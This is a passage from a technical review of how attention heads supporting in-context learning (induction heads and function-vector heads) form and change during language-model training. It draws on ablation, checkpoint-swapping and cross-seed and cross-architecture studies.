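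Yin and Steinhardt classified the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are related, since in most models a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on function-vector score.

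### Which heads the finished models rely on

Because of that correlation, a researcher who disables the heads with the highest induction scores will also disable some that carry function vectors, and may wrongly attribute the drop in performance to the loss of induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used a method they call ablation with exclusion. When they disabled induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when they disabled function-vector heads, they skipped any in the top 2% for induction. They used mean ablation on 1% to 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used to choose the function-vector heads.

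Without the exclusion, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads did. With the exclusion, the two reductions were about the same in models with more than a billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy sharply. Disabling function-vector heads and disabling induction heads had similar effects in the smallest model, but the gap grew with model size.

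These results seem to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who linked induction heads to in-context learning, but mostly because the two studies relied on different measures. Olsson and colleagues used the gap in loss between early and late tokens. Yin and Steinhardt also tested that measure and found that induction heads affected it more than function-vector heads did in models above 345 million weights. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated both ablations on three models of up to three billion weights that they had trained by different methods. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for tasks shown by examples, and induction heads mattered more for the gap in loss. As training went on, performance on the tasks improved, while the gap in loss shrank because the models got better at early tokens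 faster than at late ones.

So function-vector heads, as a group, have a present function that matters. Identifying that function requires the patching score, because ablation damage alone can't distinguish heads that do different parts of the same task. In a translation experiment in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), ablating either function-vector heads or concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning, reduced accuracy by a similar amount. But patching function-vector heads from another prompt changed the answer's language, while patching concept induction heads changed its meaning.

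### Heads that move one way

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for induction and function-vector behavior at eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores climbed slowly until the end of training. Eight checkpoints give only rough dates, but the dates are far enough apart that their order is reliable.

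Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of heads that specialized in induction. Their induction scores later fell as their function-vector scores rose. The heads that ended as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training, so none of them made the reverse change.

This one-way pattern is partly a result of timing. Even the best heads had low function-vector scores until about step 16,000, and scores were still rising when training ended, so few heads could have switched from function vectors to induction. Selecting heads by their final scores also excludes any that carried function vectors for a while and then stopped.

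The function-vector score may also give too late a date, because it depends on the whole model. A head might output a good signal for "name the capital" at step 4,000 and still score close to zero, because the model hasn't yet learned any capitals or its later layers can't yet use the signal. Task accuracy began to rise around the time the induction heads appeared, so the models could do some of the tasks long before step 16,000.

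The case does not fully meet the four conditions. The heads are the same, and function-vector heads matter at the end of training. But Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models, so their evidence for the earlier function is a score for attention to random tokens. A head can attend to the right place and copy little from it, as one of Olsson and colleagues' heads did. A falling attention score is also weak evidence that a head has stopped performing its function. In Pythia 410M, the attention of Dahiya and Blondin's suppressing head to the repeated name fell from 72% at step 3,000 to 34% at the end of training, while its measured suppression of that name grew more than eightfold.

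### Precursors or heads with two jobs

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The *precursor conjecture* is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this view, the simpler induction mechanism forms first, training builds the more complex function-vector mechanism out of it, and the complex one takes over because it is better at the tasks. The *double-duty conjecture* is that the heads that seem to change combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve several purposes.

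The precursor conjecture explains why induction heads appear first, why heads change from induction to function-vector heads but not the reverse, and why finished models can do the tasks almost as well without their remaining induction heads. Function-vector heads also tend to sit in slightly deeper layers, as one might expect of a more complex mechanism. The main difficulty, which Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge, is that some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not every function-vector head needs to go through an induction stage that the score can detect.

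This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the conjecture, in which induction in some heads might help function vectors to form in others, for instance if later layers learn to use what earlier ones copy. Scores can't test this, because the induction heads came first in every model and there was no model without them for comparison. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence for the transformation correlational and reports that suppressing copying during training didn't stop function-vector heads from developing.

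Kapl and colleagues traced the descent of attention heads in a model that grew from four layers to 36. They periodically duplicated a block of layers, and each copy then trained separately, so one early head could have several descendants. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the finished model descended from two heads in layer 2 of the original network, both of which had high induction scores before the first duplication. Six of the 12 strongest function-vector heads descended from two heads in layer 3. The main lines of induction heads and function-vector heads were therefore largely separate in this model. The function-vector heads could still have had induction precursors, since the two heads in layer 3 may have done some induction early on.

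Yin and Steinhardt reject the explanation that these heads perform both induction and the function-vector role, because ablating function-vector heads that are not induction heads still greatly harms performance. They argue that these heads should matter less if performance depended on combining both mechanisms. This objection is weaker than it looks because they exclude only heads in the top 2% for induction. A typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile, so many of the remaining heads may still do some induction. The result also concerns function-vector heads in general, and some of those that changed during training could perform both functions even if most function-vector heads perform only one.

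Double duty alone would not explain a fall in the induction score. The score is measured on random tokens, which demonstrate no task, so a head could do induction on repeated text, carry function vectors on prompts with examples, and still keep a perfect score. For double duty to lower the score, the two roles must interfere with each other on the same text. This is possible because a head has only one set of weights, but it is an extra assumption.

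### Swapping layers between checkpoints

In a small enough network, researchers can identify which part changed when the behaviour changed. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image to label. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the third, and each of the 12,800 characters kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore label the third image by copying the matching image's label from the prompt or by using an association between character and label learned during training.

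Ordinary accuracy can't separate these strategies, because both give the right answer on the training data. Singh and colleagues built four tests that can. Suppose training always paired character X with label 24, Y with 25 and Z with 26, and the query shows X:

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Answer counted as correct | Strategy that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 | Matching images |
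| Label absent | Y with 25, Z with 26 | 24 | Recall without help from the prompt |
| Label misplaced | Y with 24, Z with 26 | 24 | Recall, even if limited to labels in the prompt |
| Labels flipped | X with 25, Y with 24 | 25 | Matching images (recall gives 24) |

The networks first learned to match images, and this strategy dominated for a time. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences the two strategies coexisted, and then matching faded. The final strategy was to recall the label for a character, but only from among the labels in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to "constrained recall". Accuracy stayed below 0.1% when the right label was absent from the prompt, so the networks were not using plain recall. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, a network choosing between the two labels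 in the prompt was right 98.7% of the time.

For image matching, a first-layer head adds a record of each image to the label that follows it. A second-layer head, acting as an induction head, then finds the label whose image resembles the query and copies it. For constrained recall, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads convert the label into something like a typical image of its character, though they could not verify this directly. The second-layer head again finds the label that fits the query and copies it.

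If that account is right, only the first layer had to change. Singh and colleagues tested this by assembling networks from different checkpoints. Let $\theta_1^s$ be the first-layer weights at checkpoint $s$, $\theta_2^t$ the second-layer weights at checkpoint $t$, and $B$ the network's behaviour on the tests. Once both layers had taken shape, they found that

$$B(\theta_1^s, \theta_2^t) \approx B(\theta_1^s, \theta_2^s) \qquad \text{for later checkpoints } t$$

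The researchers combined the first layer from an early checkpoint with the second layer from later checkpoints, up to the final one. The combined networks all matched images, as the early network did, so the change of strategy came from the first layer.

These second-layer heads contributed first to matching and later to recall, so their function in the whole network changed. Their own operation, finding a fitting label and copying it, hardly changed. The evidence for this continuity is unusually strong because the final version of the layer still works in the early network.

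The first-layer heads changed function, and the evidence for this comes close to meeting all four conditions. In the main run, three of these heads supplied the record of the preceding image, and ablating them at checkpoints near the peak of image matching reduced image matching to chance. At the end of training, accuracy on misplaced labels fell from 98.7% to 57.5% without the first layer's contribution to what the second-layer heads search by, and to 59.3% without its contribution to what they copy. But these late ablations covered the whole layer, so they don't show that the same three heads were still responsible.

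### How a later strategy can help an earlier one emerge

In ordinary runs, image matching appeared before constrained recall, even though recall eventually replaced it. Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needed to learn matching first by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the preceding token throughout training. Matching never appeared, but recall still developed on almost the usual schedule, so matching was not a necessary step.

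Matching instead depended on recall. When the researchers gave characters new labels in every sequence, so that only matching could work, the networks got stuck for a long time. Matching needs both a first-layer head that records the preceding image and a second-layer head that uses the record. While both are missing, improving either one alone barely lowers the loss. On the ordinary data, a second-layer head that finds and copies labels also helps with recall, so learning to recall partly builds that head. The first layer can then complete the matching circuit quickly.

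To check this, they trained networks on the matching-only data with the second layer fixed at its final weights from an ordinary run. The networks learned quickly, but this might have been because those weights had once been part of a matching circuit. So the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on sequences with misplaced labels, where matching is useless. Second layers taken from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training also enabled matching. Earlier and later ones did not, and the later ones had probably become too specialised for recall.

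Singh and colleagues condense this into a small model with four vectors that gradient descent adjusts. Vector $a$ stands for the first-layer part of matching, $d$ for the first-layer part of recall, and $b$ and $c$ for the parts that both share. Asterisks mark the ideal values:

$$L = \left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\right)\, \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

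The product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts do. Both strategies improve $b$ and $c$, so learning one helps the other. They also compete, because the last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at once. Because of the constant $\mu$, matching can never bring the loss to zero, so recall eventually replaces it. But $d$ has 160 entries, while $a$ has 20, and $d$ takes longer to learn. In simulations, matching rises, then falls as recall takes over.

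The model predicts that matching persists when $\mu$ is zero. In the real task, matching is slightly worse because two drawings of a character are never identical. When Singh and colleagues made the query an exact copy of the image in the prompt, matching persisted as predicted, in both their small networks and 12-layer transformers. The history is less simple in some other set-ups. In one, with MLP blocks and fewer drawings of each character, matching faded and then came back.

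The second-layer heads may have originally formed partly for recall. Image matching was the first strategy to dominate, so a researcher with a series of checkpoints would naturally conclude that the heads formed for matching. But recall was probably already helping to strengthen them while it still had little influence on the answers.

### Retraining a circuit for addition

Another way to study reuse is to give a finished circuit a new task. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add numbers modulo 31, which means that totals wrap round to 0 at 31. The networks grokked, and the solution represents each number as an angle on a circle, at a few frequencies. Subtraction needs the same ingredients in a different combination, as two identities from school trigonometry show:

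$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\cos(x-y) = \cos x \cos y + \sin x \sin y$$

An addition circuit should therefore give a network a head start on subtraction. Whether it did depended on how many neurons the circuit used. Sager and colleagues estimated this from the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

$N$ is 2 if two of four neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and the other two have none. Ordinary training produced a concentrated circuit, with $N$ about 154 in the first hidden layer and about 84 neurons nearly unused. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong training signal, the network learned the same algorithm but spread it over almost the whole layer, with $N$ about 254.

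They then retrained both kinds of network on subtraction. The concentrated circuit reached 90% accuracy on new examples after an average of 640 passes through the training data. The distributed circuit needed 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 for a network trained from scratch.

One could take the 640 as proof that training had converted an addition circuit into a subtraction circuit. A further experiment, with five runs of each kind, points to a different explanation. The researchers deleted the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated network, which left its addition intact, and retrained it on several tasks:

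| New task (modulo 31) | Concentrated | Concentrated, unused neurons deleted | Distributed | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a - b$ | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| $a + b + 7$ | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| $a \times b$ | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

The network with the concentrated circuit learned subtraction 648 passes sooner than one trained from scratch. Deleting its unused neurons removed 552 passes of that lead, and about two-thirds of its advantage over the network with the distributed circuit. Most of the head start therefore seems to come from recruiting idle neurons rather than converting working ones. However, the deletion also shrank the layer by about a third, which might slow learning by itself.

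The clearest reuse was on $a + b + 7$. Every circuit learned this task about six times as fast as a new network did, whether or not it had idle neurons, because the hidden neurons could keep computing $a + b$ while the output weights relabelled the result. As with the second layer in Singh and colleagues' networks, the working part kept its operation while the parts around it changed. Networks trained on addition first took longer to learn multiplication, which doesn't use the same frequencies, than networks trained from scratch.

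A recruited neuron meets the second condition for repurposing only if it had an earlier function that mattered. Some of the idle neurons may have helped to store the training examples before they became idle. When the networks had memorised those examples but could not yet generalise, nearly all neurons had outgoing weights of similar size. But random starting weights are also similar in size, so this does not establish that the neurons had a function.

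### Telling repurposing from replacement and double duty

Suppose head H has a high induction score early in training, and by the end the model relies on function vectors. Training may have repurposed H, another head K may have taken over while H fell out of use (replacement), or H may have taken on the new job while keeping the old one. The invented figures below show the results expected under each history at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. Damage is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, from ablating one head.

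| Measurement | Repurposing | Replacement | Double duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction score of H | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Function-vector score of H | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Damage to copying without H | 10, 5, 0 | 10, 5, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Damage to tasks shown by examples, without H | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 8 |
| Damage to tasks shown by examples, without K | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 0 |

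The induction score falls in every column of the table, so it can't distinguish between the explanations. A rising function-vector score in H rules out replacement, and Yin and Steinhardt found such a rise in many heads. Repurposing and double duty differ in how much ablating H at the late checkpoint damages copying. Yin and Steinhardt's late ablations instead measured few-shot accuracy and the gap in loss between early and late tokens, for groups of heads chosen by score. To fill in the copying row, a researcher would ablate the heads that changed, at every checkpoint, and test the model on copying. It would be wise to ablate them together as well as individually, in case other heads compensate.

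H could match the repurposing column perfectly without having changed itself. The second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' networks would also match it, because their contribution moved from matching to recall while their operation stayed the same. Putting the late version of H into the early model would distinguish a change in H from a change elsewhere in the model. If the early model still copies well, H can still perform its old function, and the change was in its input or in how later layers use its output. If copying collapses, H itself changed. The public Pythia checkpoints are enough to run this test.

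## Comparing separately trained models of different sizes, seeds and architectures

Transplanting a head between two Pythia checkpoints can show what changed in that model, but not whether the change was inevitable. Induction heads might form before function-vector heads because of the training text, the architecture or the run's random initial weights. To distinguish these causes, researchers compare models that were trained separately.

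Biologists make a similar comparison when they study convergent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had nothing so elaborate, so something about seeing must favour that design. In the same way, if models with different starting weights all develop a circuit, luck is a poor explanation, and the likely cause is something the models share. The candidates depend on what differs between them:

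| What differs | What usually stays the same | What a shared circuit suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Data, objective, architecture, size, training schedule | The circuit doesn't depend on particular starting weights or on the order of the documents |
| Size | Data, objective, general design | Networks across the tested range have room for it and a use for it |
| Architecture | Data, objective | The data and objective favour the function, whatever parts carry it out |
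| Developer | Objective, much of the web text, often the transformer design | Moderate differences in recipe don't prevent it |

Finding the same attention head in two separately trained models is weak evidence of what the head first did, because it could have developed by different routes. Training might first have strengthened it in one model because it helped predict repeated names, and in the other because it helped predict repeated lines of code. Comparing finished models of different sizes also doesn't show the order in which structures form during training. Pythia-70M was trained separately from Pythia-12B and isn't an earlier stage of it. If a structure appears only in models with more than a billion weights, it probably requires a large model, but it could still form early or late in the training of those models.

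### Size order and time order

The two orders sometimes agree. A plausible reason is that a small network has limited capacity, so it should learn whatever lowers the loss most, and a large network may well learn those same things first.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' predictions with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on the last few words. The 1-gram probability of "lease" is how common the word is, and its 3-gram probability is how often it follows the two words before it, such as "signed the". As training went on, the models' predictions came to resemble 1-grams, then 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams, while the resemblance to shorter n-grams faded. It faded further in larger models, so in this respect a finished small model looks like a large one partway through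 training.

A small trained model does not always resemble an earlier checkpoint of a larger one. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each. Between about steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell at every size except the largest, and it fell most in the smallest models. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that a small model's internal representations are too narrow for the vocabulary it has to predict. Because the 410-million model had no such decline, none of its checkpoints matches the finished 14-million model.

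Size also affects when a skill appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used all ten runs of each of these five sizes, and dated a skill to the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction on one test prompt was correct. Larger models learned to continue a repeated string earlier on average. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and at 410 million weights, but some runs of smaller models never did. Tigges and colleagues found similar onsets across Pythia sizes, but mid-sized models learned the study's name task fastest. The speed-up may therefore stop somewhere above 410 million weights.

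Most studies have only one run per size, so differences between seeds can be mistaken for effects of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous loss measure, so all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created them. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a series with one run per size could show a sudden jump.

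Suppose 30% of small models and 80% of large ones learn some skill. A researcher who trains one of each would get these results:

| Small model | Large model | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 56% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 24% |
| Fails | Fails | 14% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 6% |

In the most common case, the skill seems to require the larger size, even though nearly a third of small models can learn it. Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum for addition, since no network with fewer than three layers learned it, but most three-layer runs still failed. They saw the same two clusters in 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave each copy new random weights in the final attention layer and output layer, then retrained it on a mix of news and exam questions. Because the copies shared nearly all their starting weights, this experiment probably understates how much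 fully separate runs would differ.

The order in which skills appear may vary less between models than the dates at which they appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 91 small tasks. The tasks ranged from copying a word to translating it and then spelling it backwards. They compared the models' orders by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying appeared first, and multi-step arithmetic appeared late.

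But this held only when Liu and colleagues dated each skill by the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy, such as 80%. The agreement broke down when they used the point at which the model reached a set fraction of its own best score. A fixed threshold tends to give later dates to harder tasks. If accuracy on two tasks rises over the same stretch of training, to 95% on one and 55% on the other, the first passes 50% about halfway through its rise and the second only near the end. Liu and colleagues also placed all the skills that a model never learned together at the end of its order. The stable order may therefore partly reflect a stable ranking of task difficulty.

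### What differences between seeds can test

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that much research ignores random variation between runs, which could be a useful tool. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many runs that differ only in their random starts, they are probably linked.

Comparing runs can link two events only if their timing varies enough between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average variance, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints of each model size into five states. Most runs passed through the states in a linear sequence. The early transitions came at such similar steps in every run that the researchers doubt their runs could link these transitions to the formation of circuits. If two events happen at step 1,000 in all ten runs, nobody can tell whether the second would also come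 later in a run where the first did.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million weights differed from the rest. Both had sudden spikes in their loss, returned to an earlier state and finished with worse scores. They had entered one of the states too early, long before their scores got worse. A researcher with only one of these runs would have mistaken a failed training run for a normal one.

Runs also differ more in their individual answers than in their average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same size agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. They suspect agreement peaked early because all the runs were giving the same wrong default answers. If so, near-identical behaviour early in training is poor evidence of a shared circuit.

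Baherwani and colleagues made better use of the variation by looking at single prompts, where dates differed a lot between seeds. Whatever the date, the probability of the right answer jumped at the same time as heads that had spread their attention evenly began to pick out the relevant tokens. To test whether this change in attention was enough, they took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved the prompt and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This closed most of the gap in probability, so the earlier checkpoint evidently lacked little besides those patterns. However, they chose the 16 heads because each raised the probability of the right answer on that same prompt, so the result is better evidence of what can produce the answer than of which heads training depended on.

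The largest test of Saphra's idea gave a stranger result. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training examples:

- *Equal count*: accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- *Nesting*: accept it only if, in addition, no bracket closes before it opens.

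The string "())(()" distinguishes a rule that only counts brackets from one that checks nesting, because it has three brackets of each kind but its third bracket closes nothing. All 270 models had at least 99% accuracy on ordinary examples but differed on strings like this one. Using only ordinary examples, the researchers looked for heads whose attention distinguished positions where a bracket had closed too soon from other positions. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unseen strings.

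They then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of head, which always attends to the misplaced brackets, became worse at the nesting rule. Models with another type, whose target depends on how the string ends, became better at it. Across the population, the presence of the second type therefore predicts that a model follows the nesting rule, even though these heads make the model worse at following it. Saphra's inference still holds because the structure and the behaviour are linked, but the head doesn't produce the behaviour.

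This second type of head doesn't look like a vestige, because it was more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove weights that are no longer useful. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they do something useful on ordinary strings and malfunction on unusual ones. Forcing attention to be even lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so any benefit the heads provide there is small.

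The same study contains a better candidate for a vestige. Some one-layer models trained without weight decay judged the unseen strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would fail on half of the negative training examples. Other one-layer models seemed to use this rule for a while before switching to counting. The rule may come from an early circuit that the finished model suppresses on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Nobody has isolated that circuit, but if it exists, ablating it and testing only on familiar strings would not reveal any use for it.

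### The same function in other architectures

A transformer uses attention to look back at every earlier token, while a *state-space model* reads from left to right and carries forward a fixed-size summary called its state. Mamba, the best-known example, also has short convolutions, which blend each token with the few just before it. If both designs complete repeated names, attention can't be the reason, so the training text and objective must favour this ability.

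Models with different architectures behave very similarly early in training. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and RWKV (a modern recurrent network) on the same text in the same order, using six seeds for each. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two runs gave to words in context had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. Each run ended after 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or 2.1 billion tokens in total, which is roughly when induction heads appear in Pythia. The study therefore shows that different architectures learn word statistics in the same order, but the runs were too short to show whether they also build circuits for in-context learning in the same order.

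Studies of fully trained models disagree about whether different models use the same mechanisms. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that a transformer and Mamba implement the same induction algorithm with different components. When "Ilse" appears again after "Ilse Brandvold", the transformer predicts "Brandvold" using the usual pair of attention heads. In Mamba, a convolution combines neighbouring words before they enter the state, and the second "Ilse" retrieves the pair from the state. Mamba also tends to store the pair one token later than necessary, and it isn't clear why.

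In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models of several architectures to recall which value was paired with which key earlier in the prompt. Transformers and Mamba both used induction to store the pairs as they processed the prompt, though Mamba did so through its short convolutions. Other state-space models seemed to compute the association only at the last position, in a single layer. So models with similar accuracy can have different mechanisms. On a harder version of the task, Mamba could learn transformer-style induction when its short convolutions were removed, which suggests that it normally uses them because that is easier.

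By contrast, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) argue in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* that pretrained Transformers and state-space models share one retrieval mechanism. A "gather" head condenses each segment of the prompt into its last token, and an "aggregate" head combines these summaries to extract the answer. They first cut a Llama model with eight billion weights down to the layers it needed for a multiple-choice exam. Disabling one gather head or one aggregate head then reduced its score from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing. State-space models also had both kinds of head, but their attention was blurrier and they needed more heads to get the same result.

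Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of artificial tasks and networks of at most three layers. The level of description probably matters too, because more mechanisms fit "gather, then aggregate" than "store each key with its value". One of the two state-space models that Bick and colleagues studied, Llamba, was trained to imitate Llama, so its resemblance to Llama could be due to copying rather than convergence. The other, Falcon-Mamba, is better evidence of convergence.

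Transformers and state-space models can depend on different resources even when both perform the same task. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, on an artificial task, two-layer models of both kinds improved only once their first layer could reach across a gap of 17 tokens. Beyond that threshold, the transformer's gains came almost entirely from extending how far back its attention could reach, while those of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, came mainly from enlarging its state. A change in training that delays a circuit in one design might therefore leave the other unaffected.

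Dates are hard to compare across architectures when the measure used for one doesn't apply to another. Mamba, for example, has no attention heads and so no prefix-matching score. Ablation can still date when a model starts to rely on a component, but it needs checkpoints from far enough into training. As far as Michaelov and colleagues know, theirs were the first public checkpoints of a Mamba model.

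### From copying to composition in 17 training runs

*From Copying to Composition* (2026), by Yang, Guo and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of how in-context learning develops in separately trained models. It tests models on miniature languages. In one prompt, the endings "-il" and "-or" mean small and big, and "-um" and "-nak" mean one and many. The examples are "gib-il-um" for one small gib, "vok-il-nak" for many small voks and "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The model must then produce the word for many big wugs, a combination not shown in the examples. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example, "zud-or-um", gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

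The researchers measured the model's preference by the margin

$$m = \log p_r - \log p_c$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of the form that follows the rules and $p_c$ that of the copied form. To find out which part of the prompt controlled this preference, they stopped the answer position from attending to certain tokens. Let $\Delta_e m$ be the change in the margin when they blocked the ending "-um" in the closest example, and $\Delta_q m$ the change when they blocked the requested word "many". Then

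$$D = \text{average of } |\Delta_e m| - |\Delta_q m|$$

is positive if the example has more control and negative if the request does. In Qwen3-8B, the changes were 0.87 and 10.41, so $D$ was −9.54.

The researchers tested 17 finished models. Six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the grouping, since Pythia-12B copied and Qwen3-1.7B did not. Among the models tested by blocking, the closest example had more control in those that copied, and the requested word had more control in those that strongly preferred the correct answer.

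The most detailed history is that of OLMo-2-7B. Apart from the switch of control, the dates below come from curves fitted through its checkpoints:

| Event in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Begins its answer with the right made-up word | 11 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the first attribute alone | 76 billion |
| Writes at least half of the combinations already shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
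| Usually gives the right ending for the second attribute alone | 338 billion |
| Control passes from the closest example to the requested word | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the correct new form first of four more often than chance | 1.46 trillion (1.79 trillion on new prompts) |
| Writes the new form unaided on at least 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model first acquires the parts of the skill, then changes which part of the prompt controls its answer, and only much later composes the parts. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have misdated the second step by hundreds of billions of tokens.

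The long delay is partly because the measures have different requirements. The average preference between the correct form and the copied one changed at the same checkpoint as control, 630 billion tokens, so control didn't visibly change before preference in this model. Accuracy rose above chance later because the correct form also had to beat the other two combinations, both of which the prompt had shown on other words. The start of the switch is also uncertain. When the researchers allowed for the size of the margin itself, the switch moved earlier, to between 168 and 336 billion tokens, before the estimated date for the second attribute.

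The date of the behavioural switch is fairly firm, but any particular set of heads behind it is harder to date. The five heads that most favoured the correct answer overtook the five that most favoured the copied one at 630 billion tokens. When the researchers swapped the prompts used to choose the heads with those used to score them, the date moved to 1.68 trillion tokens.

To see whether other models followed the same order, Yang and colleagues screened 16 more released models, four of which could do the task. They followed the training of those four and of two weaker ones, along with 11 older series, making 17 runs. Seven ended above chance:

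| Run | Control first switches by | Accuracy first above chance by | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion | None |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | None |
| Comma-v0.1-1T | 545 billion | 818 billion | None |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion | Control went back to the example, then switched again by 839 billion |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion | The example later regained most of its influence |
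| OLMo-7B-0424 | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion | $D$ hovered around zero until 2.3 trillion |
| Marin-8B | 2.7 trillion or earlier | 2.7 trillion or earlier | Both came before its first public checkpoint |

Only the first three runs met all six of the researchers' criteria for the order. OLMo-7B-0424 is the clearest exception, because control settled on the requested word only after accuracy had risen. OLMo-2-13B gives another reason not to assume that larger models learn earlier, since its accuracy passed chance no earlier than the seven-billion-parameter model's.

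None of the ten runs that ended below chance sustained a switch, though OpenLLaMA-7B-v2 dipped slightly below zero at its last checkpoint. This fits the idea that composition requires the switch, but some of those runs may have been too short. Pythia's training stops at 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B had trained on when it switched. Short training doesn't explain the result for OLMoE, which never switched in five trillion tokens.

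The order also depends on the task and the kind of training. When the prompts used arbitrary codes in place of word endings, OLMo-2-7B passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, and the requested word controlled the output by 168 billion, too close together to tell which came first. When the researchers trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, both changes came within the first 20 steps. They also replaced 3% of SmolLM2-1.7B's training text with synthetic documents that defined endings and then used them. At the first checkpoint, 50 million tokens later, the model had already made the switch and wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts. The slow sequence in OLMo-2-7B therefore seems to result from training on ordinary text, where examples of the skill are presumably rare, rather than from the skill itself.

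### Why seven models are fewer than seven pieces of evidence

Four of the seven successful runs are OLMo models, from one developer, Ai2. Yang and colleagues themselves decline to count OLMo-3 as independent evidence, and with it removed, only two of the three clean cases remain. If $n$ models are all equally related, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, they are worth about

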